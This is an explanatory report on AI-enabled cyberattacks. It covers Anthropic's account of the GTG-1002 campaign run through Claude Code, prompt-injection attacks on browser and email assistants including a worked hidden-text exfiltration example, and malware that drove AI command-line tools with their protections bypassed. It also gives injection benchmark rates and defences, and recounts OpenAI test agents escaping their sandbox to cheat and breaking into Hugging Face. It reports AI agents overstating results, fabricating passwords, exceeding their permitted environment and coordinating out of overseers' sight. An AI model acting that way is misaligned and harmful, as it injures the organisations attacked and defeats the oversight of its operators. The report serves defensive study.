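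Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Newly recorded flaws can be old, so the rise doesn't mean that software had become twice as dangerous. The OpenBSD flaw had existed for 27 years before it was recorded, and finding and patching it made users safer.

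The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%. If the number of recorded flaws doubles at that share, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, in this case to about 1,400. The number of attacks may not double, because a flaw counts as exploited after one known attack.

VulnCheck credited 442 flaws in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knew of attacks on only two, or 0.45%, a lower share than average. Garrity concludes that the talk of danger "isn't adding up". But at the average rate about six would have been attacked, so the difference is only about four flaws. The low rate could also mean that coordinated disclosure worked, since maintainers learned of these flaws before the public did. The catalogue omits most of the thousands of reported flaws that still have no patch, and VulnCheck's count excludes attacks that nobody has noticed.

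The totals also count every flaw equally. A crash in a program that hardly anyone runs adds as much to the total as the flaw Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. That flaw, since patched, would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked legitimate to a visitor's device.

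## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that intruders were using Claude Code to break into other organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group that the company called GTG-1002 targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded, but named no victims. It judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

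Attackers had been giving Claude more autonomy for months. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, recalled that in March attackers were still copying text out of a chatbot to build malware. In a June case, people used Claude during intrusions but directed it throughout. GTG-1002 left most of the work to Claude and stepped in mainly to approve the next stage.

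### Approval at each stage

The attackers built a scaffold around Claude Code that divided each attack into small jobs and gave them to sub-agents. It also recorded progress, so an interrupted attack could resume where it had stopped. The scaffold connected Claude to open-source tools such as network scanners and password crackers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking models to other software. The attackers misled Claude about the purpose of the work.

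| Stage | Claude's work | Human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost none | Which organisations to attack |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped networks and listed services, for several targets at once | Whether the results justified going on |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Looked for flaws, then wrote and tested exploits | Whether to use an exploit for a break-in |
| Credentials and lateral movement | Collected credentials and tested where they worked | Whether to use them, especially on sensitive systems |
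| Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | What to take and keep |
| Documentation | Recorded each step, credential and stolen file | What to do next with the access |

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude scanned a target and found a flaw that let an outsider make the target's server send requests, which can reach internal systems that the outsider can't contact directly. Claude wrote an exploit, tested it and reported to the operator, who approved using the exploit. Claude's part took one to four hours, and the operator's part took two to ten minutes.

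In another example, Claude spent two to six hours in a database, where it copied account details, picked out the accounts with the most privileges and created a hidden account for later use. In Anthropic's outline, the only human review came after these steps, when the operator spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results and deciding what to take.

### Where the 80 to 90% came from

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the campaign's tactical work, which means carrying out the attacks rather than planning them. It based this estimate on the number, speed and pattern of the requests to Claude. At its busiest, the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second, faster than a person could type. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, so Anthropic concluded that Claude was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a human reader.

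This is good evidence that software sent most of the requests, but it isn't enough to calculate a percentage. Anthropic didn't explain how it weighed thousands of automatic requests against a few minutes of human judgment. It also described what the figure measures in different ways. In its shorter announcement of the same name, the figure applies to the whole campaign, with perhaps four to six important human decisions in each intrusion. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, applied it to the number of tasks when he testified to Congress that December.

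In testimony included in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Graham gave a preliminary estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human operator. If the operator did one person's share of the work of eleven, that share was about 9%, which roughly agrees with the upper figure of 90% for the AI. But both estimates came from the same company and the same records, so their agreement is only weak evidence for either.

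The percentage also leaves out the work of building the scaffold, which Klein called the hardest part of the system and the part that took the most human labour. Suppose, with invented figures, that an intrusion takes 100 hours of skilled work, of which people do 15, and that the scaffold took people 200 hours to build. People would then do 72% of the work (215 of 300 hours) if the group attacked one target, but about 20% (650 of 3,200 hours) if it attacked 30. People could therefore reasonably disagree about how autonomous the same campaign was. A reusable scaffold is also more dangerous than a single automated break-in, because in this example each further attack would need only 15 more hours of human work.

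### Invented passwords and public secrets

Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. Some of the passwords it listed didn't work, and some discoveries it presented as important were public information. Graham added that Claude sometimes reported success when it had failed.

These errors limited autonomy because each stage depended on the one before. An agent that tries to move laterally with invented passwords wastes time and fills the victim's logs with failed logins. People therefore had to check the results before the attack continued. According to Klein, Claude listed what it had found about a target and didn't start testing for flaws until someone had reviewed the list.

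Better validators would probably have removed some of this work. GTG-1002 already had one for exploits, since a successful exploit made the target contact a machine that the attackers controlled. Ordinary code could check stolen passwords in much the same way, by trying to log in with them. Judging whether a stolen document is really secret is harder to automate. Some of the approvals may have had little to do with catching errors, because a spy agency might want a person to authorise a break-in at a foreign ministry however reliable the agent was.

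Anthropic published no error rate, so it is unclear how much the mistakes hindered the attackers. Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, suggested that they might explain why so few intrusions succeeded. But the targets were also large organisations, many presumably well defended. Without a success rate for human teams against similar targets, there is no way to judge whether a handful of successes out of 30 is good or bad.

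### Detection after two weeks

Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first attack it could confirm. Its automatic systems look for signs of hacking in how people use Claude, and one of these systems prompted staff to investigate. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its detection systems and began developing new ones specifically to detect autonomous attacks.

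Detection took two weeks, a long time when agents can go from a first scan to a tested exploit in a few hours. When a congressman asked Graham why it had taken so long, he replied that the group had hidden its location behind a private network and split the attack into parts that each looked harmless. Anthropic also found signs that GTG-1002 had passed its access on to other teams. Banning the accounts would not have removed those teams from the victims' networks, so warning the victims was at least as important.

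Anthropic could see the attack only because Claude runs on servers that the company or its partners control. An attacker who downloads a model and runs it privately leaves no record with the model's maker. Graham used this point to argue for keeping advanced chips from China, since Chinese groups with equally good models of their own would no longer need American ones.

### The dispute over the evidence

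Security companies usually publish indicators of compromise with a report like Anthropic's. These are traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses or particular tools, that other organisations can look for in their own records (Murray, 2025, *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*). Anthropic published none, and it did not answer BleepingComputer's request for technical information.

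Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had agreements, and didn't want to release them to the general public. A company without such an agreement, like the furniture maker, still had no way to check whether the attackers had been in its network. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* points to an October 2025 report in which the security company Volexity published indicators for a similar group, which had suspected links to China and used language models.

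Outsiders couldn't check the attribution to China either. Graham cited the attackers' choice of targets, the network they hid behind and their working hours, which followed the Chinese working day, with its lunch breaks and public holidays. Klein mentioned overlaps with the infrastructure of earlier Chinese state groups, and said there was more evidence he couldn't disclose. Working hours are weak evidence, since many people share a time zone and anyone can imitate a schedule. The infrastructure overlaps would be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic didn't publish the details.

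Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would use an American model whose maker was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted the publicity. The effort they put into hiding counts against this. Graham favoured a simpler explanation, that they wanted the best model available.

Other critics doubted that the campaign was new or as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said the techniques were all off the shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic agreed that the group relied overwhelmingly on standard tools, and Graham told Congress that it had used no fundamentally new techniques. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports that many researchers compared the advance with Metasploit, an exploit library that was useful to hackers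 but didn't make attacks much more severe. But Metasploit's users have to decide which exploit to try and what to do afterwards, and GTG-1002 had handed many of those decisions to Claude.

Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. The ARTEMIS trial, whose results came out a month later, is good evidence against this view. Its scaffold kept models of the same generation attacking for hours without a refusal, though it also produced many false reports. These results make Anthropic's account plausible, but they can't confirm what GTG-1002 did.

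Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic had an interest in the story, but so did LeCun, whose employer released such models. An error in Anthropic's announcement is a more concrete reason for caution. The announcement originally gave the attack's speed as thousands of requests per second, which the company corrected the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The correction doesn't affect the main findings, but outsiders had no data that would have let them catch the error.

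Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but noted that defenders still didn't know which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had to intervene. A month later, Graham testified under oath and gave more detail on detection and attribution, but added no data that others could check.

### MITRE's entry and Anthropic's risk score

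MITRE added the campaign to its ATT&CK catalogue in a release on 28 April 2026, according to its *Updates* (2026). It attributes the campaign to an espionage group with a "likely China nexus", which is more cautious than Anthropic's wording. The entry lists more than two dozen techniques, but nearly all its citations lead back to Anthropic's report, so it gives defenders a standard description of the case without independent evidence. MITRE also classes the group's attack servers as compromised infrastructure, though Anthropic never said the group had hijacked them.

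In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) applied the same catalogue to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each attacker from 0 to 100 on the threat it posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible damage. GTG-1002 scored 100, against an average of 46.8. They also wrote that its victims included critical infrastructure, which the 2025 report had not mentioned, but they didn't say what kind.

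GTG-1002 used only 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk attackers. Guru and colleagues attribute its score to how its scaffold joined those techniques into a whole attack. ATT&CK had no category for joining techniques this way. The score can't settle the earlier dispute, since Anthropic devised it and applied it to its own findings, but it suggests that a list of techniques is a poor way to recognise a dangerous agent. In October, MITRE added some techniques that involve AI to ATT&CK, along with an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

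### The same method in other hands

Ten months after the GTG-1002 report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described how far the method had spread. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including these:

| Group | Attackers | Scale | Work left to agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian-speaking spies | Targeted more than 20 organisations | Rebuilding malicious software whenever security products detected it |
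| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking spies, including two undergraduates | Targeted about 50 organisations | Searching for zero-days while the operators were away |
| GTG-50014 | Criminals with suspected links to the ShinyHunters group | In one theft, took login tokens for over 40 organisations in 34 hours | Nearly all the work of that theft |
| GTG-50020 | A Russian-speaking criminal | Attacked about 30 AI companies in four days | Finding and exploiting flaws in web applications |
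| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking political activist | Targeted 42 organisations and entered at least 14 | Reconnaissance and checking other agents' findings |

The activist got into a third of the targets, probably a higher share than GTG-1002 managed. This doesn't mean the activist was more skilled, because political parties and small media outlets are likely to be easier targets than large technology companies. But one person attacked more organisations in the spring of 2026 than a suspected state group had the previous September.

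Attackers also no longer had to build the scaffold themselves. The activist and GTG-50020 both used publicly available scaffolds such as PentAGI, which reproduce much of what GTG-1002 had to develop. In the earlier example, using one would remove most of the 200 hours of preparation and make it worthwhile to attack even a single small target.

Several groups ran their agents on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a company's software use Claude. The victim pays for the attack, and the activity appears under the victim's name. This makes the response to GTG-1002 harder to repeat, because the account behind an attack may belong to a legitimate customer. GTG-50020 stole such keys from an AI company and also tried unsuccessfully to access an unreleased Claude model.

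People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. Some routine jobs, such as renewing stolen access to email accounts, ran on a schedule with nobody involved, but this is well short of an attack without human direction. Anthropic noted that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins.

Most of the methods were familiar, including stolen credentials, phishing and unpatched devices. But the activist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and one of GTG-10007's workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The intruders all used ordinary commercial versions of Claude, not Mythos Preview or Anthropic's other strongest models.

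These cases don't show how common such attacks are, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones and sees only the use of its own models. The study of banned accounts gives a rough idea of the trend. The share of attackers at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise. Only 54 of the 832 used Claude for lateral movement.

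The evidence was also easier to check than in 2025. Anthropic published indicators for several of the groups, including internet addresses and domain names, which other organisations could search for in their own records. Two months earlier, Microsoft had separately described one of GTG-20006's methods, which used hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' devices.

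## Attacks through assistants that control a browser and files

Many companies now run AI assistants that already have access to their email, files and logged-in websites. An attacker who can influence such an assistant may not need a password or an exploit, whereas GTG-1002 had to gain access to every target itself. The usual way to influence an assistant is prompt injection, which means planting text where the assistant will read it.

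### From a planted sentence to a leaked file

Suppose a clerk at the furniture maker asks an assistant to read the suppliers' quotes in her inbox and copy the prices into a spreadsheet. The assistant can read her email, open the company's shared drive and send messages from her account. One quote comes from an attacker posing as a timber supplier. Below the prices, in white text on a white background, the attacker asks any AI assistant reading the document for a copy of next year's chair designs.

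The clerk sees an ordinary quote. The assistant's file reader extracts all the text, whatever its colour, and the scaffold adds it to the record after the clerk's request. If the attack works, the model treats the hidden lines as part of its job. It requests the designs, and the scaffold fetches them because the clerk has access to them. The model then has the scaffold email the file to the supplier. Finally, it fills in the spreadsheet as the clerk asked. The mail log shows only that her account sent an attachment to a supplier, as it does most days.

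The attack in this example works without any program malfunctioning, because a language model receives its instructions and everything else it reads as one sequence of tokens, the small pieces of text it processes. ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes the software developer Simon Willison's explanation that models can't reliably judge how important an instruction is by where it came from.

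Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, a database weakness that programmers can prevent by sending commands and data separately. Language models have no equally strict separation. Developers can label which text came from the user and which from a document, and train a model to respect the labels, but this only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the document. OpenAI calls prompt injection an open challenge for its browser agent, and according to The Decoder, the company said in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

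### Willison's "lethal trifecta"

Willison (2025) warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can steal a user's data when an agent combines three things: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker may control, and a way to send information out. The clerk's assistant could read the shared drive, read the supplier's quote and send email from her account. If any one of these had been missing, the designs would have stayed in the company.

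This test is useful because it doesn't depend on how good the model is, but it is hard to pass. An email account alone meets all three conditions, since it holds private messages, accepts mail from strangers and can send replies. Even an assistant that can't send email may be able to leak data if it can open web pages, because the address it requests can contain stolen text.

An attack that deletes data can require less access than one that steals it. During early trials of its browser agent, Anthropic sent the agent an email that posed as a security notice and asked for messages to be deleted. The agent deleted the user's emails without asking. The attack sent no data out of the mailbox, so blocking the agent's outside communication would not have prevented it.

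Browser agents are especially exposed because they bypass the same-origin policy, which browsers have enforced since 1995. The policy generally prevents a script on one website from reading data from another, even if the user has both open. An agent that works across tabs can read both. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of seven browsers with built-in agents. In four of them, text on one page could make the agent read another site's data.

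Other researchers had similar success later in the year. The security company LayerX got several AI browsers, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, to leak credentials, according to *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026). In July, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026). Their targets included Anthropic's browser agent Claude for Chrome and the memory where some agents keep notes between sessions. An instruction planted in these notes can affect tasks unrelated to the document it came from.

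### The Nx packages

In August 2025, attackers used coding assistants on victims' machines without having to hide an instruction in a document. They first compromised Nx, a popular software build tool that developers download from npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. The attackers exploited a flaw in the project's automated GitHub workflow and stole a token that let them publish new versions, according to Datadog's *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (2025).

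Malicious versions of the Nx npm packages appeared on 26 August and stayed up for just over five hours (Kurmi, 2025, *s1ngularity*). They stole cryptocurrency wallets, access tokens and the keys developers use to log in to servers. The malware also used the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q to search for and steal data, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025). JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025) reports that the malware started these assistants with a setting that bypassed their built-in protections.

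Victim counts differ. BeyondMachines' *Supply chain attack uses AI Tools to compromise NX developer package* estimates that the first wave hit about 1,400 developers, based on the number of malicious repositories (online code folders) the attack created. In a second wave two days later, the attackers used stolen tokens to make more than 5,500 private repositories public, affecting over 400 users and organisations. *The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025), a personal blog post, gives higher totals of 2,180 accounts and 7,200 repositories. These may combine several waves, and the blog is weak evidence for the exact numbers.

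The blog also overstates the assistants' role when it describes the victims as developers hacked "by their own AI assistants". The malware was already running on each machine and could collect credentials itself. The assistants were useful because they could search for secrets in places the attackers hadn't anticipated, but the published counts don't separate what the assistants found from what the malware found alone.

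Defences against planted text would have done little here, because the malware instructed the assistants the way a user would. The last defence was the model's willingness to refuse. In Anthropic's 2026 tests of 61 malicious requests in Claude Code, without further safeguards, the model behind Claude Fable 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time and Claude Opus 5 refused 83.6%. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest refusal rate of the models compared, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A search for stored passwords might also be harder to refuse than an obvious request for malware, since developers have good reasons to run one on their own machines.

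After the attack, npm required two-factor authentication from everyone who maintains Nx packages and stopped accepting the kind of token the attackers had stolen. These changes closed the route into Nx, but malware that reached a machine some other way could still start an assistant.

### Anthropic's browser tests since 2025

Anthropic gave 1,000 customers early access to Claude for Chrome in August 2025. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. The agent worked without asking for approval at each step, a mode Anthropic didn't recommend, so the rates would probably have been lower for a careful user with the default settings. Willison (2025) still called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate", a reasonable judgment about a program that can read someone's email.

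In November 2025, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. The company later tested the same model against stronger attacks written by professional testers. With the best safeguards of November 2025, 16.7% of these attacks succeeded, only slightly fewer than the 17.6% without them. The two tests used different settings and graders, but the stronger attacks probably account for most of the increase from 1.4%. The earlier test measured resistance to the attacks Anthropic knew about at the time.

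Newer models did much better on the stronger test. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that attacks that reached Opus 5 succeeded 3.8% of the time without additional safeguards. With current safeguards, none succeeded against Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5, all in scenarios Anthropic considered low-severity. This is a large improvement in about a year. But Anthropic chose the attacks and ran the test, and Opus 4.5's history is a reason to expect higher success rates when testers write new attacks.

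Attack success rates also depend on how the agent works. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen.

### What repeated attempts do to the rates

Gray Swan, which also took part in the ARTEMIS trial, runs a benchmark that allows comparisons between developers. It contains 1,804 attacks from public contests, in 37 scenarios that involve coding, using tools and operating a computer through its screen. Anthropic published these results with Fable 5.1:

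| Model | Broken after 1 attempt | After 10 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | not given | not given | 9.2% |
| Most other developers' models | not given | not given | 24% to 53% |

Anthropic left out models that contestants had attacked directly, because the attacks would have been tailored to them. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with some filters on but no special protection against injection, and Anthropic didn't know which safeguards the competitors had. The differences between developers are large enough that these details probably don't explain them. In Anthropic's earlier results, from a smaller set of attacks, the figure for Opus 5 was 2.0% after 15 attempts. It more than doubled when Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks from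 the benchmark for the Fable 5.1 report.

For Opus 5, the earlier formula for independent attempts roughly predicts the increase from one attempt to 15. At a 0.4% success rate per attempt, it gives a 5.8% chance of at least one success in 15, and the measured rate was 4.8%. The formula fails for Opus 4.6 operating a computer. At 17.8% per attempt, it predicts 79% after eight attempts, but the measured rate was only 78.6% after 200, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others. Safeguards reduced the rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%, which is still a high risk for a user whose assistant reads hundreds of messages a week.

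An attacker that learns is more dangerous than one that repeats itself. Gray Swan trained an automatic attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. These are the results for its strongest version, with and without probes, Anthropic's detectors for planted instructions:

| Model, with extended reasoning | Attempts that succeeded, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Attempts that succeeded, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
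|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

For Fable 5.1, the probes stopped more than three quarters of the successful attempts, but they blocked every successful attempt in only two of the 38 scenarios. An attacker with 200 tries needs only one to succeed. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because the attacker practised on the same scenarios it was scored on. Real attackers usually can't see the assistant's setup, and repeated failures may expose them.

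Attackers can send one message to many people. If each of 1,000 assistants had an independent 0.1% chance of obeying it, the chance that at least one would obey would be about 63%. But assistants that run the same model tend to fail on the same messages, and an attacker could test messages privately on that model before sending any.

Other developers have published fewer comparable results. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content, as it would for the clerk's assistant. In *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office tasks from the security vendor PromptArmor, attacks succeeded against leading models from every provider. PromptArmor claims it is the only known benchmark with a successful attack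 on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

### Approval, permissions and isolation

The simplest defence is to ask the user before anything risky happens. In the pilot, Claude for Chrome asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. The clerk might have stopped the theft if the assistant had asked her whether to send the chair designs to a timber supplier. But she would also have to approve every legitimate email, and people who see many harmless requests tend to stop reading them. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, a participant approved an out-of-scope attack by choosing it from the agent's list. Anthropic has since moved away from asking each time, and the browser agent now approves actions automatically if they pass a safety check.

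Permissions limit the damage without relying on anyone's attention. Users can block the agent from particular sites, companies can restrict it to a list of approved ones, and the pilot excluded financial services. These limits also help when an agent exceeds its task without being attacked. However, they reduce what the assistant can do, and a limit on sites can't separate the malicious quote from the clerk's private messages, because both are in her inbox. The firm could still protect the designs by giving the assistant its own account with access only to purchasing files.

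A stricter defense is to run the agent in an isolated session, either in a browser with no saved logins or on a separate machine with copies of only the files it needs. An attacker who plants an instruction can then steal little. This suits research on public websites, but an agent without logins can't read its user's email or use the company's internal systems, which is much of the reason for having a browser agent.

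### Detectors and separate models

Anthropic's current defence has two main detectors. Probes look for planted instructions in whatever the agent reads and warn the model if they find any. A second model, the classifier, compares each action the agent is about to take with the user's request and blocks the action if it doesn't match. A planted instruction that looks like normal business could pass both, so Anthropic is too hopeful in some cases when it argues that an attack has to defeat each one independently. If the clerk had asked the assistant to reply to each supplier, an email to the timber supplier would have matched her request, and only the attachment would have been suspicious.

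Besides raising false alarms, detectors can reduce users' privacy. The automatic check has access to the latest screenshot of the user's browser, and Anthropic may keep a copy. Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Fable 5.1 has a filter against hacking requests that passes suspicious ones to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the strongest attacker, the filter passed on about 64% of requests. Every successful attack came from an answer by Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter may have passed on the most dangerous requests, so this doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted them all.

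Anthropic also trains its models on a growing library of successful attacks. But *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may consist mostly of one attack in slightly different words, so its size is a poor measure of how many kinds of attack it covers.

A stricter approach is to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. For the clerk's task, one model would receive only her request and write a fixed plan to open each quote, extract the supplier's name and price, and enter them in the spreadsheet. Another model, with no tools, would read the quotes and return only the names and prices. Ordinary code would check that each price is a number. The hidden lines could still make the second model return a wrong price, but they couldn't make the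 assistant send an email, because the plan doesn't include that step.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that extends this idea by tracking where each piece of data came from and checking rules before a tool may use it. CaMeL completed somewhat fewer test tasks than an undefended agent. It works best when the user can say in advance what should happen, and is poorly suited to a request such as "deal with whatever this customer needs", where the plan has to depend on the text of the customer's email. Somebody also has to write and maintain the rules.

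### Can an injection spread?

A planted instruction could spread between assistants by making each one copy it into its own messages. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated this in a laboratory in *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024). An email made an assistant leak personal data and include the same instruction in its replies, which could then infect the next assistant. The experiment is good evidence that such copying is possible, but it used test assistants built on models much weaker than those of 2026.

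Whether an outbreak grows depends on two numbers. If each compromised assistant sends the text to m others, and a share s of those obey it and pass it on, then the number of newly compromised assistants grows from one round to the next when

m × s > 1

Each assistant would have to reach at least 27 others if s is 3.8%, the rate for Opus 5 in the browser test without additional safeguards, and more than 1,000 if s is 0.1%. The real threshold could be higher, because the tests measured only whether an agent obeyed a harmful instruction once, and spreading also requires the agent to copy the text intact and have permission to send it. The threshold could also be much lower within one company, where all the assistants may run the same model and read the same shared files. Limiting assistants to drafting messages for a person to send would slow the spread, but that person would have to read every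 draft.

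## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a hacking test in an environment that OpenAI had tried to cut off from the internet, and they left that environment to look for a way to cheat. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and no outsider had hijacked them with planted text.

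The case is unusually well documented. Hugging Face published a reconstruction of the attack, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, released *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

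### The test environment

The test, ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks. In each, an agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and has to write an exploit that retrieves a hidden flag, as in XBOW's challenges. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that its products use to block dangerous hacking requests.

Each agent had its own sandbox, with no direct connection to the internet or to other agents. The agents could install software packages through Artifactory, a storage service from JFrog that OpenAI ran internally. All the agents shared Artifactory, which could fetch packages from the internet. The agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in Artifactory that let them reach the internet through it. They also left notes in its storage where other agents would find them.

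About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, but without its usual filters.

### The warnings of 27 June and 5 July

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file |
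| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices message board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator access to Artifactory |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports a scan of OpenAI's research network. Staff trace it to ExploitGym but let the test continue |
| 4 July | The agents' heavy traffic makes Artifactory crash |
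| 5 July | After another alert, staff discover that agents have taken over Artifactory, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests with a rebuilt Artifactory |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset |
| 11 July | Agents obtain secrets from a Hugging Face server and, at 16:07, run their first command on one |
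| 12 July | Agents gain administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines |
| 13 July | Agents download private source code, and Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down ExploitGym |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

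The warning of 27 June came two weeks before agents ran their first command at Hugging Face. The staff who investigated the warning found that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call team still advised that there was no need to stop the test, and OpenAI's report doesn't explain why.

On 5 July, staff found stronger evidence: an unauthorised user account and add-ons that let agents run commands inside Artifactory. They repaired the flaw the agents had used, withdrew the shared login, rebuilt the service and informed JFrog. This was a reasonable response to faulty software, but OpenAI then gave agents the same kind of task with access to the same service, and they found another way out within a day of the restart.

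Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI cleared the message board after the July outage. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the clearing was only a side effect of rebuilding Artifactory, and the leaders responsible for the response didn't know that the board existed or why it was important. However, another team had seen message board activity in late May, and the responders of 27 June had identified the board. The company therefore had most of the information it needed before the attack, but the people who decided to resume the tests didn't have it. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

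### What the agents reached

Hugging Face automatically processes the datasets that users upload so that visitors can preview them. The agents uploaded malicious datasets that made this system first reveal internal credentials and then run the agents' commands. They then gained higher privileges and moved into other systems, as intruders usually do.

By OpenAI's count, the agents ran commands on 41 production workers, the parts of Hugging Face's live service that process datasets. Less than 13 hours after the first command, they had administrator-level access to several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. In at least one cluster, this access was initially read-only. They also collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging, and used a stolen key to join its private network, through which they downloaded four private code repositories.

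The agents did little damage compared with what an intruder seeking to extort money could have done with the same access. Hugging Face found that they had opened only five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a similar test. It found no tampering with the models and software that its users download. One agent submitted a change to a private code repository, but the change never went into production. Another agent held a key that it could have used to delete running machines, but in its recorded reasoning it cited "huge ethical risks" as a reason not to do so.

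Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents, in roughly 6,280 groups. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts:

| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping the sandbox and setting up an outside base |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Breaking in and moving into the clusters |
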